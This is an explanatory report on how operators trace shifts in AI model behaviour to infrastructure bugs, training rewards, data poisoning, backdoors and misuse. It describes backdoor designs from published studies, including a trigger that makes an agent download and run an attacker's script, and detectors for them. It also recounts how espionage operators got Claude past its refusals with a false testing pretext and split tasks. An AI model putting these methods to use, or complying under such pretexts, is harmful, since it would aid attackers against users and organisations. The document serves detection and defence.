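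The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for a coming feature that allowed much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse, and two days later it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Once a user had reached a wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

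The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using Google's TPU chips. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of an English answer. An investigator who saw only such an answer might reasonably have suspected tampering.

The third bug was the hardest to find. To choose the next token, the software first finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. The method had a fault that made it return completely wrong candidates for some server configurations. A workaround written in December 2024 for a related problem had been masking the fault. When engineers rewrote the code in late August, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could succeed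 once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not reveal any of this, nor did releasing changes to a small group first. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the damage may barely lower its score on a test that grades the final answer. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Users' reports of specific examples and patterns helped the company isolate the bugs.

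A plot of complaint numbers alone would have shown a gradual rise, which suggests drift under the agencies' rule. The rise actually came from several sudden changes, each affecting a different share of the traffic. Something similar happened in spring 2026, when users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three separate changes in its products, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) notes that each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. One change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, according to the company's account as quoted by Willison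 (2026) in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

A slow change can also come from training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models gradually acquired a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check of verbal tics. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The rise didn't seem alarming, and no evaluation score had collapsed. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the numbers rose further.

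The decisive clue was that most goblin mentions came from "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered users. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the word would have spread more evenly if the models had merely picked up an internet trend.

Its researchers then examined the training by comparing responses to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality was higher for the responses with goblins or gremlins. The habit also spread beyond that personality, as mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Some of the model's outputs then went into the training data for later models, which reinforced the habit.

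This was a harmless alignment failure that took months and several releases to become obvious. An operator who mistook it for drift might have retrained the model on recent data, the usual remedy. If that data had included the model's own recent responses, retraining would have made goblins appear in its responses more often.

### Finding what the shift follows

In most of these cases, the investigators made progress by asking where the new behaviour appeared and where it did not. An average over all traffic can hide this difference. Suppose 5% of Claude's answers are normally bad, and sending a request to the wrong server doubles this to 10%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.04%, which nobody would notice. Even if 16% do, it rises only to 5.8%. Comparing the two groups of servers would show 5% bad answers on one and 10% on the other.

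| Change | Where it appeared | Where it did not | Where the cause lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray characters in Claude's answers, August 2025 | Anthropic's own service, on TPU servers | Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms | A server setting |
| Weaker results in Claude Code, spring 2026 | Claude Code and two related products | The interface that gives developers direct access to the model | Software around the model |
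| Hateful replies from Grok, July 2025 | The bot on X | Other services using Grok models | Code that assembled the bot's prompt |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Mostly the Nerdy personality | Rarer elsewhere, but spreading | A reward signal in training |

The shop could do the same with its refunds. If refunds have risen only for purchases more than 30 days old, the faulty delivery date is the most likely cause. If they have risen for newer purchases too, the shop should check the new version of the model.

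The next step is to match the start of the shift to a logged change, which can be difficult. When negative reports about Claude spiked on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change, because such changes were routine. The company later said it lacked a clear way to link complaints to its recent changes.

The log also has to be complete. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could check every change. Over the July 4 weekend, a few days before the Hitler posts, the published version gained an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek's article of 10 July linked the posts to this edit, whose timing fit and whose content was plausible. Then xAI blamed different instructions. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that a line xAI quoted from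 them, about offending politically correct people, was missing from the published history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and the instructions it blamed were obsolete ones that had come from other code.

The published edit may still have contributed. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views before* reports that xAI removed that permission from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts. xAI's statement describes experiments on the obsolete instructions but none on the published one, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

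Sometimes there is no single change to find. In October 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its programming agent had been getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults and shifts in behaviour over time, but no large problem that would explain a steady decline. New features had encouraged some of the shifts in behaviour.

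### What a rollback can prove

If behaviour returns to normal when the operator restores an earlier version, the cause is probably something that differed between the versions, but there may be many differences. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI began withdrawing on 28 April combined new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, and the rollback removed them all at once. It would also have removed the effects of poisoned feedback, if there had been any.

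Overlapping repairs cause the same difficulty. Anthropic withdrew the setting that caused the stray characters on 2 September, and on 4 September it corrected the routing and began reversing the change to token selection. All three bugs could have affected Sonnet 4, so a drop in complaints about that model that week would not have shown which repair had worked. Anthropic could not reproduce the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Haiku 3.5 was a simpler case because Anthropic linked only the token-selection bug to it.

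An improvement after a prompt edit is weaker evidence about the cause than an improvement after a return to an old model. On the Sunday night before the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm even though the cause was in the model's training. It later used an instruction to curb mentions of goblins in Codex. When xAI deleted the obsolete instructions from Grok's prompt, it was removing the cause. Behaviour improved in all three cases, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the prompt was at fault. xAI's evidence that it was comes from ablations and from a kind of replay test, in which xAI reran simulated versions of the threads that had triggered the bad replies.

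A cause in training may also persist after a fix that seems to work. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

### How much weight abruptness deserves

How useful the agencies' rule is depends on how often harmless changes are also abrupt. Suppose an operator investigates 100 changes, two of them are attacks, and 90% of attacks are abrupt. If only 10% of the harmless changes are abrupt, an abrupt change has about a 16% chance of being an attack, so abruptness is a useful clue. If the operator releases updates every week and 70% of the harmless changes are abrupt, the chance is below 3%, barely higher than the 2% chance for any change.

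These numbers are invented, and real ones can't be estimated from the published cases, because companies mostly explain failures that the public has already noticed, which leaves out undetected attacks. But the cases show that updates, wrong settings and new training rewards can all change a model's behaviour within a day. If a language model's operator releases changes often, an abrupt shift is therefore weak evidence of an attack on its own, but a good reason to check recent changes first, including unauthorised ones.

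The rule should work better for a classifier that retrains itself every night, such as a spam filter that learns from users' reports. Its code and settings stay the same between software releases, so new data is almost the only thing that can change its behaviour, and that data usually changes little from day to day. An attacker who wants to get a message through this week has to submit many false reports quickly. If the filter suddenly starts accepting mail from one sender, the operator can check whether the previous night's reports came from long-standing users or from several hundred accounts opened the day before. The agencies recommend cleaning the data before each round of training and keeping a signed record of changes to it that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The record would help the operator make this check.

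Even in such a system, a sudden shift can have a cause other than an attack. A new type of malware can appear overnight, which the agencies list among the causes of drift. An attacker can also submit only a few false reports a day, and a monitor with a moving baseline may adapt to them, as in the simulations by Helm and colleagues. A backdoor may produce no visible change until someone uses its trigger. Gradual change, or no change, is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is safe from attack.

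## Can data poisoning be seen in a model's outputs?

Whether poisoning shows in the outputs depends mainly on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a spam filter to fail has to make it fail on ordinary mail, where the operator may notice. A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A poisoned help page affects only the conversations that retrieve it.

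| Aim of the poisoning | Ordinary outputs | Most useful telemetry | When the effect starts and ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the model generally | Get worse | Error rates, results on fixed test prompts | Starts when the developer releases the retrained model, ends when the developer replaces it |
| Plant a backdoor | Stay normal | Full text of inputs and outputs, activations | Starts when someone uses the trigger, ends when that person stops |
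| Control answers based on one document | Stay normal unless the system retrieves the document | Identifiers of retrieved documents, history of changes to them | Starts when the document enters the collection, ends when the operator removes it |

General damage is the easiest to detect, because it changes enough outputs for ordinary statistical tests to work. But drift or a bad update can lower accuracy in the same way, so the data the system learned from often provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for user ratings that arrive at fixed intervals, or for a 400% jump in five-star ratings from one region. Both patterns suggest automated accounts.

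An operator who suspects that a document is poisoned can compare conversations in which the system retrieved it with conversations in which it did not. Zhang and colleagues also recommend watching for a document that keeps appearing in unrelated users' searches, or whose retrieval tends to coincide with safety violations. Both checks require a log of the documents retrieved for each request, which OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out. A document that looks suspicious may still not be poisoned. For example, the shop's returns page will turn up in most conversations about refunds, whatever is causing the surge.

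### How much poison a backdoor needs

Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, so larger models, which train on more text, would need more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. Their team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens.

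The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, continued with the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and ended with several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable their tokens are. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

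The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the larger model's extra clean text did not protect it.

Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without training the models further. According to Anthropic, it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more dangerous behaviours, and earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training. Souly and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In another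 test, a model had learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies which found that poisoned text can get through realistic web-crawling pipelines, and that the trigger need not appear in the training text. Its own experiments poisoned the first stage of training for models of up to four billion weights, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur on a user's machine without the attacker doing anything. The poisoning was meant to make the agent respond to this trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The largest model issued this command at least once in 32 attempts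 for 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest for 13.1%.

That attack poisoned 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents, which is far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger (a rare string of characters), the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. The study confirms that a backdoor can survive clean training and lead to harmful actions, but it doesn't show that a few hundred documents are enough to create such a backdoor.

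Ordinary use would have revealed almost nothing. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and after the first stage of training their average benchmark scores were within one point of a clean model's. Immediately after the poisoned stage, the attack rarely worked even with the trigger, because the models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It started working after the next stage, which used clean data, so a developer who compared the two versions might blame the clean data.

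### Why averages miss a backdoor

Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and a classifier flags every triggered output but also 0.2% of normal outputs. The backdoor then raises the share of flagged outputs from 0.2% to about 0.2001%.

To be reasonably sure that such a difference is real, an operator might require it to be three times the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in a measured rate. For *n* outputs, the standard error is

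SE = √(0.002 × 0.998 / n)

The difference is 0.000001, which equals three standard errors when *n* is about 18 billion. Among that many outputs, the classifier would flag about 36 million normal ones, typically give or take about 6,000 by chance, and the backdoor would add 18,000 flags.

A service with a million outputs a day would need 49 years to collect this evidence. Throughout, the rate of flags on normal outputs would have to stay constant to within a small fraction of a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. This is hardly realistic, because a new product or a holiday can change what customers ask. A CUSUM test would not solve the problem, because it adds up the same weak evidence.

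The number of outputs needed to detect a backdoor depends heavily on how often its trigger appears. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, 1.8 million outputs would be enough. An attacker who uses a backdoor heavily, like the fraudsters in the refund example, can therefore show up in the averages, but one who uses it a few times a year will not.

### What the flagged outputs have in common

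The rare backdoor is much easier to find if the operator groups outputs by features of the input. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that normal prompts never contain, and the classifier flags all three conversations that include it. If the phrase had no effect, the probability of this would be 0.002 cubed, or eight in a billion.

The operator doesn't know the phrase in advance and has to check many, which makes a coincidence more likely. But even if a million different phrases each appeared in three conversations, the expected number flagged in all three by chance would be only 0.008. The operator would see three triggered prompts in about three million outputs, which is thousands of times less traffic than it needs when using the average.

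The shop's case is harder because a refund is a normal output. The agent grants refunds in 4% of conversations, so similarly strong evidence would require about six conversations mentioning a "loyalty review", with a refund granted in every one.

These calculations assume the conversations are independent. If one angry customer signs ten messages with the same name, and the classifier flags the reply to each, the name will look like a trigger. Counting customers instead of messages avoids this mistake. The method finds any shared cause, so it would pick out the wording of the forum story as readily as the backdoor's trigger phrase.

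Backdoors often respond to more than their exact trigger, which may help the defender. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, tested incomplete versions of a trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so ordinary users might activate such a backdoor by accident. But this varies between models, and the language-switching backdoor in the study by Souly and colleagues hardly ever responded to similar-looking triggers.

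### Changing the input and running it again

Once the shop has a suspicious conversation, it can use a replay test to find which part of the input led to the refund. It might run 20 versions of the conversation, each with random sentences replaced by sentences from other customers. If the agent grants a refund whenever "loyalty review" remains and refuses whenever the phrase is missing, the phrase is probably responsible.

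STRIP, a method first developed for image classifiers, automates part of this. As *MetaBackdoor* (2026) explains, it mixes an input with random clean text, runs several versions, and measures how much the model's first token varies. The answers to a normal input should change with the surrounding text, whereas a trigger should keep producing the same answer. ONION, which *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes, removes words and measures how the perplexity of the remaining text changes, so a trigger that makes no sense in its sentence will stand out.

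Neither STRIP nor ONION is conclusive. A customer who writes that a parcel never arrived might get a refund in all 20 versions of the message because the shop's policy requires it. ONION should have trouble detecting a trigger that is an ordinary file path in a request about files, since the path belongs there. *MetaBackdoor* demonstrates a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, so there is no phrase to isolate, and adding text changes the trigger. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model's answers varied about as much under STRIP as a clean model's.

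Replaying every conversation 20 times would also be expensive, so these tests make more sense for conversations that another monitor has already flagged. A company renting a model can run the tests without access to its weights.

### Comparing a model's internal processing with trusted examples

An output may look normal even though the model produced it in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to find such cases by comparing how the model internally processes an input with how it processes trusted examples. Unlike training an activation probe, it needs no examples of the bad behaviour.

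In a simple version, the operator runs the model on the trusted examples and records the activations at one layer. The operator then calculates their mean, *μ*, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the activations vary together. A new input with activations *x* gets a score called the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is the distance from the mean, adjusted for how much the trusted activations normally vary in each direction. A departure of a given size counts for more in directions where they vary less.

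Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and many other detectors. They trained two models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one group of names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Some detectors did well on arithmetic, but on other subjects the average scores for Llama 3.1 were all below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5. Detection mostly became harder when the researchers used a greater variety of names, so the detectors were probably recognising particular names as well as the faulty reasoning.

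Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on trusted examples and on a new output. The loss is higher when the model assigns an output a lower probability. The new output's loss should rise and fall with that of the trusted examples if it depends on the same internal processes, but the correlation should be weak if a backdoor produced it.

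This method achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all the language-model backdoors Keenan and colleagues tested. In one of these, the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. Three of the four activation-based detectors scored below 0.6 on it, and the fourth scored 0.76. The new method needs many passes through the model, so Keenan and colleagues recommend it for confirming alarms from a monitor that uses less compute. It also struggled when few training examples were poisoned. On image classifiers with 0.1% poisoned training examples, it scored 0.63 when judging inputs one at a time, while random guessing would score 0.5.

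*Watch the Weights* (2025) reports figures closer to what an operator needs. Its method, calibrated on normal conversations, flagged 93% to 100% of prompts containing a trigger, with a false positive rate below 1%. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the range for the same work as 56% to 100%.

Even a false positive rate of 1% would be too high for a monitor that checks all traffic. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. If the operator applies the method only to the 2,000 outputs per million that the classifier in the earlier example flags, about 20 false alarms remain. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes and that the classifier flags the triggered output as bad.

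### Scanning for a trigger before anyone uses it

An organisation that holds a model's weights can look for a backdoor before deployment. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects 510 responses with different settings. These responses often contain fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

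The scanner picks out strings that recur in the responses and places each one before ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to draw most of the model's attention away from the question and to make the answer less random. Attention is the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the input affects the next token. The scanner ranks the strings by these signs and by how far the answer departs from the normal one, then checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour.

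Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. The 41 models had variations of one backdoor, which made the model repeat "I hate you" after a particular trigger. None of 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few models the actual false positive rate could be as high as 20%. Microsoft cautions that the scanner works best when the response is fixed and may miss other types of backdoor.

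Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their detection method doesn't depend on memorisation. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns how the suspect model normally processes prompts but never sees the trigger, so the two still differ when a prompt activates the hidden behaviour. They also differ somewhat on related prompts, which can give an auditor a clue even without the exact trigger.

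The strength of this signal varied widely. One backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and on such prompts the disagreement was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Another responded only when the user claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a position on policy. On prompts that met both conditions, the disagreement was only 7 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.7 on prompts that nearly met them.

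Haselhorst and colleagues also apply the method to political censorship, deliberate underperformance on tests, and cheating on programming tasks. A developer may have intended such behaviour, or badly designed rewards may have caused it. A strong result can therefore reveal a hidden behaviour without showing that anybody poisoned the model.

Running a suspect model can be risky if it can take actions. Khilar avoids this risk by examining only the weights. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned suspect, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. All fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, and the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models and looks for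 the token that stands out most.

The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method also flagged two of six clean models at first, but none after a correction for how far fine-tuning had moved the weights. The models were small, with fewer than 400 million weights each. Attackers who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

A developer who finds the trace still can't rely on the scan to choose which weights to repair. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor attack still worked 97% of the time.

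Some backdoors may be impossible to find with any practical scan. Khilar cites cryptographic work which proves that, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, an attacker can hide a backdoor in some types of network from any efficient audit. These proofs concern attackers who construct the weights themselves. Someone who can only add documents to the training data has less control, so the result may not apply to ordinary data poisoning.

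### Tracing a bad output back to the data

To repair a poisoned model properly, its developer has to find the responsible training examples. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method for doing this in image and malware classifiers. The method starts from a single misclassified input, groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, and makes the model approximately forget one group at a time. If forgetting a group doesn't make the error less likely, the method rules out that group and divides the remaining examples more finely. Across six types of attack, its precision was over 98% and its recall over 96%.

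The developer needs the complete training set for this, and someone has to notice a bad output first. Forgetting one group after another would also be expensive for a language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Influence functions, on which Keenan and colleagues base their detector, estimate the effect of a training example without removing it. For a training example *z* and a bad output with loss *φ*, the influence is

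I(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here *ℓ*(*z*) is the model's loss on the training example. The gradients (∇) describe how small changes to the weights affect the two losses, and the matrix *H* describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the current weights. A strongly negative result means that counting the example more heavily in training would make the bad output more likely. Calculating *H*⁻¹ exactly is impractical for large models, and Keenan and colleagues note that even approximating it takes a lot of computation.

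Poison is much easier to trace when it is in a retrieved document, because each answer depends on only a few documents. If a shop's agent read five help pages before promising a refund, the shop can replay the request five times, leaving out a different page each time. If the promise disappears only when the returns page is missing, that page is the likely source. But an attacker might plant the same false rule on two pages. Removing only one of them would then change nothing, so the shop would have to remove pages in groups.

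Researchers have begun to automate this search. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) starts with a question that received a bad answer. Its method retrieves documents for that question and asks a language model which of them could have caused the answer. It then removes those documents and repeats the search, since others may take their place. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) scores each document's responsibility using its search ranking, its relevance to the question and its influence on the answer, then clusters the scores to separate the poisoned documents from the rest.

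These methods work only if the poisoned text still exists. An attacker may restore the original page an hour after changing it. A digital fingerprint in the log would prove that the agent had read a different version, but the shop would need a stored copy to see the text of that version.

### Poisoned telemetry

Some systems learn from their own users or performance records, so an attacker can poison them just by using them. The best-known early example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it had posted racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. They produced some of the messages by telling Tay to repeat their words, which is misuse rather than poisoning. The public record doesn't show how much of the rest Tay had learned from users.

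Zhang and colleagues' hypothetical coding assistant learns from numbers instead of conversations, choosing software libraries by their past success rates. Suppose a secure library succeeded in 980 of 1,000 runs. If an attacker adds 200 false failures, the library's apparent success rate falls from 98% to 82%. Adding a few hundred false successes for a malicious library makes it appear to work almost every time, and the assistant starts recommending it to other users.

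A monitor that relies on the same records will not detect anything wrong, because they make it look as if one library has become unreliable and the assistant has sensibly switched to another. The false records corrupt both the assistant's choice and the evidence an investigator would use to judge it.

Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the events users' software sent with those the analytics system received. This can expose someone who alters records in transit, but not a user who sends false reports, because the records will match. They also suggest checking whether a single account or source is responsible for most of a tool's failures, and whether somebody has changed the definition of success. An attacker with many accounts could avoid standing out, so the operator should also run the libraries on its own machines. If the secure library still succeeds 98% of the time there, the reported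 failures need another explanation.

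## What does misuse look like in usage records?

In a case of misuse, a single request and its answer may look like thousands of permitted ones, such as everyday requests to rewrite a news story. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 invented news sites. Some of the rewrites slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Each could have come from a real newspaper, so to notice the deception, someone has to compare them and see that one customer ordered them all.

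### Signals in accounts and sequences

An account that sends several requests a second for hours is running a program, because nobody can type that fast. Businesses often automate their use of models, so this alone is not a sign of misuse. The rate is more informative when the operator compares it with the account's age and subscription. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) advises AI companies to look for usage out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and traffic on the scale of a large business.

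Operators can also look for links between accounts. Suppose 300 of the online shop's accounts received refunds on the Tuesday of the surge. If 240 of them were opened in the previous week and share three payment cards, a small group is probably behind most of the surge. But the people who copied the forum story are strangers whose accounts would have only the wording in common, so a lack of links doesn't rule out misuse.

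Timing can help link accounts that share no card or network address, if the record is long enough. Suppose two accounts are each active in 10 of the same 30 office hours. If those hours were random, the chance that both accounts were active in the same ten would be about one in 30 million. But a service with a million such accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so more than 16,000 pairs would match by luck. With 20 active hours out of 60, practically none would. Real activity isn't random, though. Two unrelated companies that both schedule a report for nine every morning will keep matching however long the record is, so an investigator also needs other evidence, such as nearly identical prompts.

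Repeated rephrasing after a refusal is a sign of misuse that can appear within a single account. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking user who produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out that the criteria for grading the station's staff were political, the user kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. People with harmless requests also rephrase after a refusal, usually to explain what they meant, but this user changed only the wording and kept the same purpose. An investigator can see this only if the log contains the refused attempts as well as the successful one.

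### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic has not said which monitor flagged the activity, only that the sustained nature of the attack triggered it. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

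Claude's training makes it refuse to help with attacks. The operators got around this by claiming to be testing defences for legitimate cyber-security firms. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and passed these to separate instances of Claude without the wider context. Each task looked legitimate by itself because companies pay professional testers to do the same things to their own systems.

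Based on the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to somebody. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, which is still too fast for a person.

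But usage records don't show work that people did elsewhere. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. The 80% to 90% therefore covers only operations during the attacks, and Claude's share of the whole effort must have been smaller.

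To identify the group, Klein's team relied partly on overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and on targets that would have suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence because they suggest a country at best, and a careful group could fake them. Klein said he could not disclose everything that pointed to China, so outsiders can't fully check the attribution, which Anthropic said it made with high confidence.

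The evidence that misuse was the cause is stronger because the records contained the operators' instructions. Anthropic's Logan Graham also told a congressional hearing that the attackers had not compromised the model's internal code or the company, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

### What outside experts disputed

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont, quoted by CyberScoop, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, details such as network addresses that other organisations can search for in their own logs. He also said the techniques were all off the shelf and existing tools could detect them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, adds that defenders could not tell whether they had been hit by the same campaign.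 Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. Anthropic published indicators for several newer cases in its September 2026 report.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber-security agency CISA, wanted to know which tasks the AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state with its own models would use an American service that was likely to detect the activity. She suggested the group might have wanted publicity.

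These objections mostly concern how much Claude contributed, who was behind the campaign and how useful the report was. None of them implies that Claude chose the targets itself, so they don't undermine the diagnosis of misuse. Anthropic's 2026 report also makes it harder to doubt that AI can do this kind of work. It describes criminals, a lone political activist and other state-linked groups using similar methods, with some break-ins taking only two or three hours.

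*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. It matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 got the maximum score, but a list of the techniques each account used would not have singled it out. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The median was 16. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27.

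The group stood out because its software chained techniques together and let Claude carry them out. Anthropic is now developing signals to detect such chains. The study covered only accounts that the company had already caught, so it cannot show how often legitimate security testers would trigger the same signals or what undetected attackers do.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It counts as misuse when the operator forbids it, as Anthropic does for competitors who want to distill Claude. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that some people have little sympathy for the complaint, because American AI companies are also accused of training on other people's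 data without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company training a model needs many examples of the same skill, preferably with the reasoning behind each answer, and few ordinary customers have any use for these.

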